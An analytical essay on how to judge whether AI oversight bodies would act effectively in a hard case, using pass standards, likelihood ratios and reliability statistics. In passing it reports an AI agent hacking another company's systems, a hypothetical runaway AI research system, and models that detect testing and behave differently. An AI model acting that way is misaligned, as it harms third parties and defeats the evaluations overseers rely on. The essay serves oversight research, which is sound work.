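# Judging whether an AI oversight institution works before it has faced a hard case

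## Oversight bodies, routine work and hard cases

An AI oversight institution is a body whose job is to check what AI developers do and to act on what it finds. Governments have founded most of the existing ones since late 2023, and a few AI companies have set up their own committees. Their work so far consists mainly of meetings, joint tests, guidance documents and requests for information. Few have had to stop a powerful company from doing something, at short notice, while the company's lawyers argued that they had no right to. A legislator who relies on such a body, or a ministry that pays for it, therefore has to judge whether it could do this from its ordinary work, its legal powers and staff, stress tests, exercises, forecasts and the histories of regulators in other industries.

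### Four kinds of body

The bodies differ most in what they can force a developer to do. Regulators can force the most, and the clearest current example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Office may request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may cover source code, the servers that host the model and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), up to everything the provider's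 own employees can reach. The Office started with one of its milder powers, sending a first batch of formal information requests on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A government testing institute examines models without regulating them. The UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models by testing them before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) rates the Institute highly but notes that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the goodwill of the laboratories. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that British oversight lacked, among other things, statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting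 and a power to stop. The government had already tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Until such a clause becomes law, the Institute tests what developers choose to show it. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, also tests models before release under agreements with developers, including Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026).

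Institutes of this sort have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are nine countries and the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's meeting in Seoul and its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The network produces common methods, but any power to compel developers belongs to its members within their own jurisdictions. That power varies widely. The EU can fine a company, while the British institute can only make requests.

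The last kind of oversight body is part of the company it oversees. The best-known example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its board. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Such a committee can halt a launch without going to court, which no testing institute can do. But it has no authority over other developers, and it would have to overrule the executives who run its own company.

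### What makes a case hard

Most of what these bodies have done is routine coordination, and joint tests are the clearest example. In July 2025 the network published its third joint test, after earlier rounds in November 2024 and February 2025. The AI Security Institute lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, who wanted to align how they test agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The European Commission notes in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. The work was useful and technically difficult, but everyone who took part wanted the test to happen, a late result would have harmed nobody, and a member that disliked the plan could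 have opted out. A body's routine record consists of work like this, done when nobody powerful resisted and little was at stake.

A hard case is one in which an oversight body must act quickly and on incomplete information against a party that can resist, even though doing so will hurt the body or its sponsors. A party that wants to resist will look for legal grounds, so it usually disputes the body's authority too.

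An event in July 2026 came close to being a hard case. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, days before the EU's new powers began. A similar intrusion would be harder to handle if the developer fought the regulator. The agent might still be running somewhere, so a week's delay could allow more harm. The logs of what it did would be on the developer's servers. The developer would have more engineers and lawyers than the regulator, and it could threaten to keep its next model out of Europe. If the regulator took the current model off the market, businesses that depend on it would complain to the politicians who set the regulator's budget. The developer might also argue that European law doesn't apply because the agent ran on a research model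 that it never offered to anyone in Europe. Officials might not agree that the event was a crisis.

A testing institute that publicly accuses a laboratory risks losing access to that laboratory's next model, and without models it has nothing to test. Voluntary access helps the institute's routine work run smoothly, but it also means a laboratory can withdraw access after a confrontation.

A hypothetical network of testing institutes, called the example network here, has 40 staff and has completed 24 joint test rounds, all successfully. Its size is realistic, since Stan puts the evaluation unit of the EU AI Office at 36 people. Its 24 rounds are eight times as many as the real network had completed by July 2025. None of them involved a hard case, such as a developer refusing access or the network having to tell a member government something unwelcome.

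### Five steps, and where bodies fail

To handle a hard case, an oversight body has to notice that something has happened, assess how bad it is, decide what to do, act on the decision, and stand by it when the other side pushes back. These steps require different resources. To notice problems, the body needs channels through which people can report them. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers inside AI companies and another for complaints. Assessing a problem takes technical skill, and the AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. Deciding requires someone who has the authority to sign and is willing to risk being wrong in public. Acting requires a legal power, or at least some leverage.

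Whether an oversight body can hold firm in a hard case depends mostly on people outside it: judges, ministers, budget committees and allied governments. The American testing centre shows how much influence they can have. *AP sources* (PBS News, November 2026) reported that the centre's staff, who belong to an independent division of the Commerce Department, had begun to report informally to a White House office. A company will find it very hard to resist a warning about a model if the White House backs the warning, but the warning will probably be withdrawn within a week if the White House wants it gone.

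OpenAI's board failed at the fifth step in November 2023, when it reached a decision and carried it out but could not keep it in force. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were giving up their seats. This was a failure at the fifth step whether or not the dismissal was wise.

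Some invented figures show how much the weak steps matter. Suppose a body notices 95% of real dangers, and correctly assesses 95% of those it notices. It then brings itself to a decision in 70% of the cases it has assessed, carries out 70% of its decisions, and holds 50% of those under pressure. Each figure applies only to the cases that survived the step before, so they multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.50 ≈ 0.22

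A body that looks excellent to any visiting technical expert performs in about 22 out of 100 hard cases. Perfect noticing and assessment would raise that only to about 25, while raising the last figure in the chain from 50% to 75% would bring it to 33. The example network's joint rounds give practice in assessment and perhaps a little in noticing, so all 24 successes are evidence about the part of the chain that was probably strong already.

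### An early attempt to judge a government

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, tried to judge how well the US federal government could handle three hypothetical AI emergencies. In the first, a company lets an AI system automate its research until nobody can control the result. In the second, a foreign power steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months somebody finds an inexpensive way to bypass the safeguards that stopped it from helping with biological weapons. The researchers asked how officials would find out about each emergency and what they could then do.

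Wasil and colleagues divided the task into detection, escalation and response, and found gaps in all three. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability during training, outside a formal safety test, had no duty to tell the government. A junior official who heard about it anyway might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why an AI system's skill at AI research matters to national security. Officials had only recently begun to think about many of these scenarios, and had little idea what response they would require. The researchers recommended written plans with agreed triggers, a clearer division of duties between agencies, and regular drills to find weaknesses.

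For the runaway research system, they also recommended that within 48 hours the government halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring AI experts and national security experts together. This is nearly a standard for judging a government, because it includes specific actions and a deadline, but it doesn't specify which agency would order the halt or under what law. In the other two emergencies, nobody can recall the weights once a thief or the general public has them, so the recommendations are almost all about prevention, and a government would have to be judged on what it did before the emergency.

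The paper compares laws and institutions with invented stories, and contains no observations of officials under pressure. Its inventory is also partly out of date, because several of the reporting duties it relies on came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The procedure is still sound and easy to repeat for another government or another year.

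### Why response gets so little attention

Two years later, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found a similar imbalance in the safety policies of AI companies. The policies detail preventive measures, such as which tests to run and which results should delay a release. They cover in much less detail how laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would work together if prevention failed. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap and attributes it mainly to companies bearing the cost of slowing down, narrowing a release or keeping people on standby, while the benefit spreads to everyone. Managers also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because it leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Standby capacity also declines without steady funding, with live monitoring reduced to occasional check-ins.

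Mengesha is mainly concerned with developers, but much of the argument also applies to public bodies. A minister who funds 24 joint tests can announce each one, but a litigation team funded for a legal fight that may never come gives the minister nothing to announce for years, so it is easy to cut.

The support for all this is indirect. Mengesha draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, and on experiments about climate cooperation in which joint investment collapsed when players were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay. None of this measures how much response capacity exists for AI. Legislators do sometimes act in advance, as the EU did when it passed the AI Act in 2024, two years before the July intrusion. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware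 attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concludes that governance made in a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions and monitoring, and that attempts to build these from nothing afterwards are likely to fail.

As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file dated if-then plans in advance. Each plan would state the threshold that would make them act, the action they would take, and the resources they have set aside for it. Those that failed to act when their own threshold was met could forfeit a bond.

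### Writing a pass standard

A pass standard applies much the same idea to the oversight body. It is a written statement, made in advance, of what the body must do in a hard case, and by when, to count as having performed. The person judging the body should write it before looking at the body's record, because someone who has read through 24 successful test rounds will be inclined to define good performance as the sort of thing the rounds contain. In advice passed on by the AI Security Institute, the French evaluation institute similarly tells its fellow testers to settle first what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step.

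In the scenario where the developer fights, its agent has broken into another company's systems, and the developer disputes jurisdiction and refuses access to the model and its logs. Day 0 is the day the developer learns that its agent was responsible, and the victim announces the break-in the same day. The table gives one possible standard for a regulator with powers like the EU's and another for the example network, which has no such powers.

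| Step | Regulator with EU-type powers | Example network | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Opens a case and names the official in charge, with or without a report from the developer | Opens a case and alerts every member | Day 5 |
| Assess | Records how severe the intrusion looks, how sure it is, and what the withheld logs could change | Agrees the same among members, from the victim's logs and public evidence | Day 10 |
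| Decide | Signs an access order with a seven-day limit, or a reasoned decision to close the case | Signs a warning, or a reasoned decision to close the case, even if one member objects | Day 12 |
| Act | Serves the order on Day 13; if access has not come by Day 20, bars the model from the market provisionally | Sends the warning to member governments and publishes the developer's refusal | Day 21 (regulator), Day 13 (network) |
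| Hold | Keeps the measure in force unless new evidence or a court requires a change | Keeps the warning public even if the developer ends voluntary testing | Day 90 |

The deadlines are a matter of judgement, but European rules offer some reference points. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which most of the leading providers have signed, a developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. A developer that denies jurisdiction may send no report at all, so the regulator has to open its case by Day 5 whether or not it has received one.

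Under Article 91 of the AI Act (European Commission online edition), the Commission can demand documents and information, and under Article 92 it can demand access to the model. The access request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons, time limit and the fines for refusal, and the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. A competent office needs days rather than months to do this.

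Barring the model on Day 21 would be fast but lawful in principle. The European Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must show a prima facie infringement and urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. An office that had skipped the assessment would struggle to show either. A fine would come too late to contain any damage, because the provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. Findings sent on Day 21 could not lead to a fine before Day 42.

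The standard also needs a deadline after which talks count as failed. The European Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. An official told Tech Policy Press much the same, using the phrase "constructive dialogue" (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). This approach is sensible for ordinary compliance questions, and it will settle many disputes. But a developer that wants time can always prolong the dialogue by proposing another meeting. In the table, talks have failed if they have produced no access by Day 12. A real settlement should still count as a pass. Under *Article 93* the Commission can make commitments that a provider offers in a dialogue binding, and a binding commitment to open the logs within a week would serve as well as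 an order, while a promise to cooperate further would not.

Reasonable people will want other numbers. Day 21 looks slow next to the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allow for halting a runaway system, but a lawyer for the developer would call it recklessly fast. It is much better to have that argument before the event, when neither side knows whom the answer will help.

### Two kinds of error, and luck

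If the standard contained only this scenario, a body could pass by barring every model at the first rumour. So the standard also needs a second scenario that opens the same way but has a harmless explanation. For instance, the victim might have hired the developer to test its defences, and one department had not told another. The body passes this second scenario if it closes the case by Day 12 and takes no action against the model.

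As Mengesha observes, false alarms wear away credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. Counting correct calls does not distinguish between these errors. Suppose that 20 alarms reach a body in a year and only two involve real danger. A body that never acts is right 18 times out of 20, or 90%. A body that acts on both dangers and on three harmless cases is right 17 times, or 85%, yet almost anyone would prefer it. Anyone judging the body therefore needs to know both the share of real dangers on which it acted and the share of harmless cases in which it intervened.

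Results can also mislead because of luck. Suppose the regulator in the scenario spends six weeks arranging meetings, and no one is harmed only because the agent happens to do nothing more. A second regulator bars the model on Day 21 on good evidence, and the logs later show that the agent had stopped by itself on Day 1. The second regulator acted well on what it knew, but it will probably be blamed for the disruption. Over hundreds of cases, luck would even out and results would be a fair guide. But an oversight body may face one hard case in a decade, so the judge has to look at its conduct, meaning what it knew on each day and what it did with that knowledge. This is possible only if somebody keeps a dated record at the time.

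Judging conduct also has a weakness, because a body can meet every deadline with uninformative assessments. For example, "severity uncertain, monitoring continues" would meet a Day 10 deadline without helping anyone. One remedy is to give a few outside specialists the same evidence, without telling them what happened later, and ask what they would have concluded by Day 10. If they find a serious danger that the body missed in its assessment, the body failed at that step, however the agent behaved afterwards.

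## What a routine record can show

The example network has completed all 24 of its joint test rounds, and a minister could fairly conclude that it is well organised. But the pass standard for a hard case is a signed warning by Day 12, even if one member objects. The 24 rounds help predict whether the network would meet that standard only if a network that couldn't meet it would have been more likely to fail some of the rounds.

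### Likelihood ratios

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Here the two explanations are that the network is strong, meaning that it would meet its pass standard in a hard case, and that it is weak and would not. If strong networks produce some piece of evidence twice as often as weak ones, the ratio is 2 and the evidence counts in the network's favour. If both produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't help tell them apart. Similarly, a cough hardly helps a doctor tell pneumonia from bronchitis, because most patients with either illness have one.

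To use the ratio, the judge turns a probability into odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The probability that the network is strong depends on both the ratio and the judge's starting estimate. A ratio of 3 raises an estimate of 50% to 75%, but raises an estimate of 10% only to 25%. The method is standard in forensic science, where the vast majority of experts on inference and statistics regard it as the logically correct way to evaluate evidence, according to *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of how to explain such ratios.

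### Twenty-four successes and one partial test

The example starts at even odds, although the history of comparable bodies would supply a better starting figure. Suppose a strong network completes each routine round 99% of the time and a weak one 97%, because bad management occasionally causes a round to collapse. The chance of 24 successes in a row is then:

strong: 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.786  
weak: 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.481  
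likelihood ratio: 0.786 ÷ 0.481 ≈ 1.63

Odds of 1.63 to 1 are a probability of about 62%, so several years of unbroken success have raised the judge's estimate by 12 percentage points. This increase assumes that weak networks are noticeably worse at routine work. If they also complete 99% of their rounds, the probability stays at 50%.

The second assumption may well be closer to the truth. According to the AI Security Institute, the real network's joint tests were meant to refine best practice. It is hard to fail at that, because even if two institutes get different results from the same model, the difference is a useful finding. The participants also decide for themselves whether a round has succeeded.

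Even the 62% figure assumes that the 24 rounds are independent. In practice the same people run most of them with similar methods, so whatever made the tenth round succeed probably helped the eleventh too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, for safety-critical software, assuming independence can make an assessor overconfident, though it doesn't always. If the network's rounds were certain to all succeed or all fail, 24 successes would be no more evidence than one. The ratio would then be 1.02 and the probability about 50.5%.

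A partial test, meaning a real event with some features of a hard case, can reveal much more. For example, a developer might withdraw its model three weeks before a joint round and ask the network to keep quiet about it. Nobody is in danger, but the network has to choose between disclosing the withdrawal and protecting its access to the developer's next model. Suppose strong networks handle such an event well 80% of the time and weak ones 30%.

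| Evidence | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the network is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 routine successes, starting from 50% | 78.6% | 48.1% | 1.63 | 62% |
| The same, if weak networks are equally good at routine work | 78.6% | 78.6% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Partial test handled well, starting from 62% | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 81% |
| Partial test handled badly, starting from 62% | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 32% |

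Handling one partial test well would raise the probability that the network is strong by as much as about 48 more clean rounds. Handling it badly would more than cancel the gain from the whole routine record. Routine failures can be informative too. If a strong network fails 1% of rounds and a weak one fails 3%, one failure in the 24 rounds would have made the probability about 35% instead of 62%.

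All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The result is also sensitive to them. If strong networks handle the partial test well 70% of the time and weak ones 50%, a success raises the probability that the network is strong from 62% to only about 70%. But a critic and a defender of the network can still use the method to find where they disagree. Each can write down how often a weak network would have produced the same record, and they can then argue about that estimate.

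### What a run without failures rules out

A clean record also puts a limit on how often the network fails at routine work. If it fails any given round with probability p, it completes 24 in a row with probability (1 − p)²⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

An observer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 11.7%, in the sense that any higher rate would produce 24 rounds without a failure less than one time in twenty. A shortcut, called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 24 rounds it gives 12.5%, which is slightly too high because the rule is an approximation for larger numbers. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 patients. They wanted to remind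 surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death, that a complication may not have happened yet.

A perfect record sets a looser limit than most people expect. The network would need 59 clean rounds to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%, the rate assumed above for a strong network. At four rounds a year, 299 rounds would take about 75 years.

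More importantly, the limit applies only to trials of the same kind. A surgeon's record of removing 24 gallbladders without injuring a patient helps predict how the next removal will go, but not how heart surgery would. The network's 24 rounds likewise support a prediction about a twenty-fifth round with willing participants. The network has had no hard cases, so the same method can't rule out even a 100% failure rate on them. It would need to handle 14 hard cases without failing before an observer could be 95% confident that it fails at most one in five, which would take 140 years at one hard case a decade.

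### How engineers met the same limit

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. No one demands such reliability from an oversight body, but hard cases are so rare that even a modest requirement is difficult to verify for the same reason.

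Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that an observer who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Similarly, an observer who began with no view about the network's success rate should give even odds that it completes another 25 rounds without a failure.

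Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a program's reliability depends on where people use it. Test results predict later performance only if the tests resemble real use, and engineers had no way to measure how much more stressful one environment was than another. The problem is worse for an oversight body. A joint round and a fight over jurisdiction differ in the people involved, what they want and the consequences of a mistake, and nobody can measure how much more stressful one is than the other.

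In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that their basic message still held after nearly two decades. They said that what an assessor can establish depends on the particular system and the evidence available about it, and denied having set the fixed numerical limit that some readers had inferred. Faster computers had made very long test runs practical, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the scoring method could be trusted. Similarly, a network that used AI agents to run 300 rounds a year would soon have enough rounds, but a sceptic would then want to know who had decided that each was a success.

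### Reasoning from the worst case

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, but seldom enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for this situation, now called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is below some target. They then use the test results to update every complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement, and report the least favourable answer.

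In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars. In their model the worst case has two possible failure rates, one good and one bad, much like the strong and weak networks used here. They calculated how far a car must drive without a fatal accident before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The distance is 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, and 476 million miles if the assessor is only 10% confident of this.

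They then supposed that the car had driven its 69 million miles in one city and the company wanted to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the first record counts in full and the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car must drive another 19 million miles in the new city. At 80%, it must drive about 170 million, far more than the first city required. A small doubt that the two places are alike removes most of the value of a very long record. Few people would claim to be even 80% sure that a testing network is no more likely to fail in a confrontation with a developer than in a joint test.

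Past a certain point, more clean miles in the first city can reduce confidence in how the car will perform in the second. At 80%, a near-perfect record makes it increasingly likely that the first city is exceptionally easy for the car and the second is not. Salako and Zhao found a related effect, in which a run with no failures can justify less confidence than a run with a few.

The example network could show the same pattern. Suppose a weak network completes 99% of its rounds because it never insists on anything that might delay one, while a strong network completes 97% because it sometimes does. The likelihood ratio for 24 clean rounds is then 0.61, which lowers the probability that the network is strong from 50% to 38%. A judge should find out why the rounds went smoothly before giving the network credit for them.

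Worst-case reasoning requires a much longer record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared assessors who wanted to be about 99% sure that a program would handle its next 46 tasks. One who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely needed to see 4,602 successes, while a cautious one who committed to only part of that assumption needed 46,861. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic figure may do damage when someone uses it in a later decision. For example, a minister who treats every untested body as weak might abolish a good one. A sensible minister would act on the best estimate and keep the worst case beside it, to see how much of the estimate comes from the record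 and how much from prior opinion.

### Entries that do separate strong from weak

Counting successes and failures also loses detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. It can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They calculated how much trouble-free running an assessor would need after one failure to regain the confidence lost. Taking the type of failure into account made that amount about a thousand times larger in some cases, and with weaker prior evidence no amount was enough. An oversight body that reports only "one unsatisfactory outcome" similarly leaves out the type of failure, which is what someone assessing it most needs to know.

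The most useful entries record occasions when the body risked something, such as its access, its budget or a minister's goodwill. A weak body would usually have avoided the risk. Four entries in the table count in a body's favour, and the last counts against it.

| Entry | Where an outsider would find it | How someone could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| A finding that embarrassed a sponsor | Published test reports, read beside the sponsor's announcements from the same weeks | The sponsor agrees to mild criticism beforehand, or has already fixed the fault |
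| A refused request that the body pursued | Follow-up letters obtained through freedom-of-information requests, court files, annual counts of refusals | The body demands something it doesn't need, and the developer gives way by arrangement |
| A deadline that the body enforced | Dated requests and replies, penalty notices, lists of extensions | The body sets a date that everyone can meet, or quietly extends it the day before |
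| Published disagreement | Dissenting notes in joint reports, conflicting results for the same model, minutes | Members disagree about wording or a minor benchmark and hide the real dispute |
| A decision reversed after lobbying | Draft and final texts, lobbying registers, officials' meeting diaries | The body presents the retreat as a response to new evidence, or wins credit by refusing a demand that nobody seriously made |

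Suppose that, over 24 rounds, 40% of strong networks and 10% of weak ones publish at least one finding that embarrasses a sponsor. The ratio is 4, so publishing such a finding raises the probability that the example network is strong from 62% to 87%. If it has published none, the ratio is 60% divided by 90%, or 0.67, and the probability falls to 52%, which cancels nearly everything the network gained from its 24 successes. The lack of such findings counts for less if the network never had anything embarrassing to publish, so the judge should check whether a sponsor's favourite company submitted a model that did badly and, if so, whether the report mentioned it.

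Staging reduces the ratio because it lets weak bodies produce the same entry. If 30% of weak networks could arrange a harmless embarrassment, the ratio would fall from 4 to 1.33, and the finding would raise the probability only from 62% to 69%. The best check is whether the body suffered consequences for what it did. A developer that resented a report may have cancelled its next test, and an offended ministry may have delayed the budget. These consequences are much harder to fake than a stern press release, and they often appear in separate documents written by people with no reason to flatter the body.

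International bodies need to take particular care to publish disagreement, because their members prefer to announce what they agree on. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US testing centre, described a "preliminary consensus" after network members met in San Diego in December 2025, and said that the consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts. The other members may have been persuaded, or they may have thought the point was not worth a dispute with the US. A short list of the questions on which any member still disagreed would help readers judge which explanation is right.

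The pass standard allows a body to drop a measure when new evidence or a court requires it, so a reversal isn't always a sign of weakness. New evidence in the file, dated before the reversal, supports the body's decision in a way that a series of meetings with the company does not. Outsiders may be unable to see the file because voluntary testing agreements often protect commercial information. A ministry that funds the body can ask to see it in confidence, and should count a refusal as part of the body's record.

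Several entries in the record can come from a single episode. If the network pursued a refusal, enforced a deadline and overruled a dissenting member in the same dispute, multiplying the three ratios together would count the same evidence of courage three times.

### Whether routine work builds readiness

People who run joint tests would object, with good reason, that the rounds strengthen the network as well as showing how strong it already is. Officials who have worked together 24 times know whom to call, trust one another's measurements and use the same terms. In an emergency they could agree on an assessment in an afternoon, while strangers would argue about method for the first week.

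Some evidence supports this, including the Chatham House finding that crisis governance works best when it builds on existing institutions. The best measured evidence comes from medicine. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano, of Harvard Business School, studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania who operated at more than one hospital. They reported in 2006 that a surgeon's patients at a hospital were less likely to die if the surgeon had recently done more operations there. Operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. A likely reason is that surgeons do better with colleagues and routines they know, which is what the defenders of joint testing claim about officials.

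But the surgeons were repeating the same operation, and the benefit didn't carry over when they operated at another hospital. In a hard case, the network's officials would have to deal with lawyers, ministers and a hostile company, most of whom took no part in the rounds. The Chatham House comparison suggests that having an institution is better than having none, which is a reason to rate the example network above one founded last month. But it doesn't help to tell a strong network from a weak one when both have completed 24 rounds.

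To change the ratio, a study would have to compare bodies that have already faced hard cases. Suppose it found 20 that performed and 20 that failed, and that 16 of the first group and 8 of the second had long routine records. A long record would then have a ratio of 2 and would raise a judge's estimate that a body will perform from 50% to 67%. If 16 in each group had long records, the ratio would be 1. The researchers would also have to rule out money as the explanation, since a well-funded body can afford both more joint tests and better lawyers. They could check whether bodies did worse after their routine work stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a change of host city.

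The study would also need to separate trust among members from trust between members and developers. Trust among members should make it easier to agree on a warning by Day 12. Trust between members and developers gets models delivered on time, but it may make an official reluctant to accuse people who have been helpful for years. If that reluctance had the larger effect, a long and friendly record would have a ratio below 1.

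## Checking powers, staff, information and independence

A network can complete 24 test rounds without showing whether it could act against a developer. A design audit lets an outsider check, before any confrontation, whether a body has the means to act. It compares what the body would need in a hard case, as set by the pass standard, with what its laws, staff, information and budget provide. A regulator that must serve an access order on Day 13 and bar a model on Day 21 needs the legal power to do both, evidence good enough to justify both actions, and courts that leave them in force. The example network only has to publish a warning, so its inability to fine anyone does not count against it.

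### Six questions and their documents

| Subject | Question | Document that should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Can the body make a developer hand over evidence, or stop, without its consent? | The founding statute and the rules made under it |
| Access | Can it examine models and learn of incidents without the developer choosing what it sees? | Access agreements, incident-reporting rules |
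| Staff | Could its own people finish an assessment if the developer stopped answering? | A list of filled posts, working papers from a past evaluation |
| Money and appointments | Would its budget and its head survive a quarrel? | Budget law, rules on dismissal, the dates on which past heads left |
| Speed | How many days pass between an alarm and a binding decision? | Rules of procedure, dated case files |
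| Appeal | Does a measure stay in force while a court considers it? | Appeal rules, past court orders suspending measures |

These documents usually describe the body at its best, so the auditor has to compare them with what happens in practice.

Legal powers are often untried. The European Commission has long been able to order interim measures in competition cases, but its order against the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2019 was the first in 18 years. Officials who have never used a power have no earlier order to copy, and their lawyers can't be sure how a judge will read the statute. The auditor should ask when someone last used each power and, if nobody ever has, whether a draft order exists.

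Some oversight bodies have no power to stop a system. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for overseeing technology, most of them for AI, on a scale from strong to failing. For the ability to correct or halt a system, Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration strong because it can recall a medical device, and the UK's AI Security Institute failing because it can't block a release. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, got only a "strained" rating, although a treaty backs it. A state can leave that treaty at 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, and a developer that can afford to leave a market can escape oversight in a similar way. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost accepts that others could reasonably rate the borderline cases differently.

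Oversight bodies mostly learn about incidents from the developer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's reporting deadlines of two and five days with newer American ones. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. But when a developer has reported nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it had no incidents or decided that none had to be reported. The auditor should look for a second source, such as whistleblowers, victims or cloud companies, and check whether the body has ever opened a case based on information from one.

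Access to models has the same weakness. In Britain, Rost notes, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a laboratory declines to provide a model before release, so a refusal may never become known. Nuclear inspectors are better placed because they can take environmental samples and study satellite images. An AI evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often detect that they are being tested and behave differently. It therefore matters whether the testers chose their own tests and could publish a result that the developer disliked.

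Staff lists tend to overstate a body's capacity, because they may include vacant posts and people on loan. If 15 of the example network's 40 staff run evaluations and nine of those belong to national institutes, a government that dislikes a warning can recall its people. The auditor can learn more from the working papers of a finished evaluation by crossing out every step that relied on the developer's engineers, computers or test results and seeing how much of the assessment is left. The result also goes out of date as staffing and workload change. Rost reports that the Food and Drug Administration has cut its workforce by about 15% while the number of devices it must review has grown.

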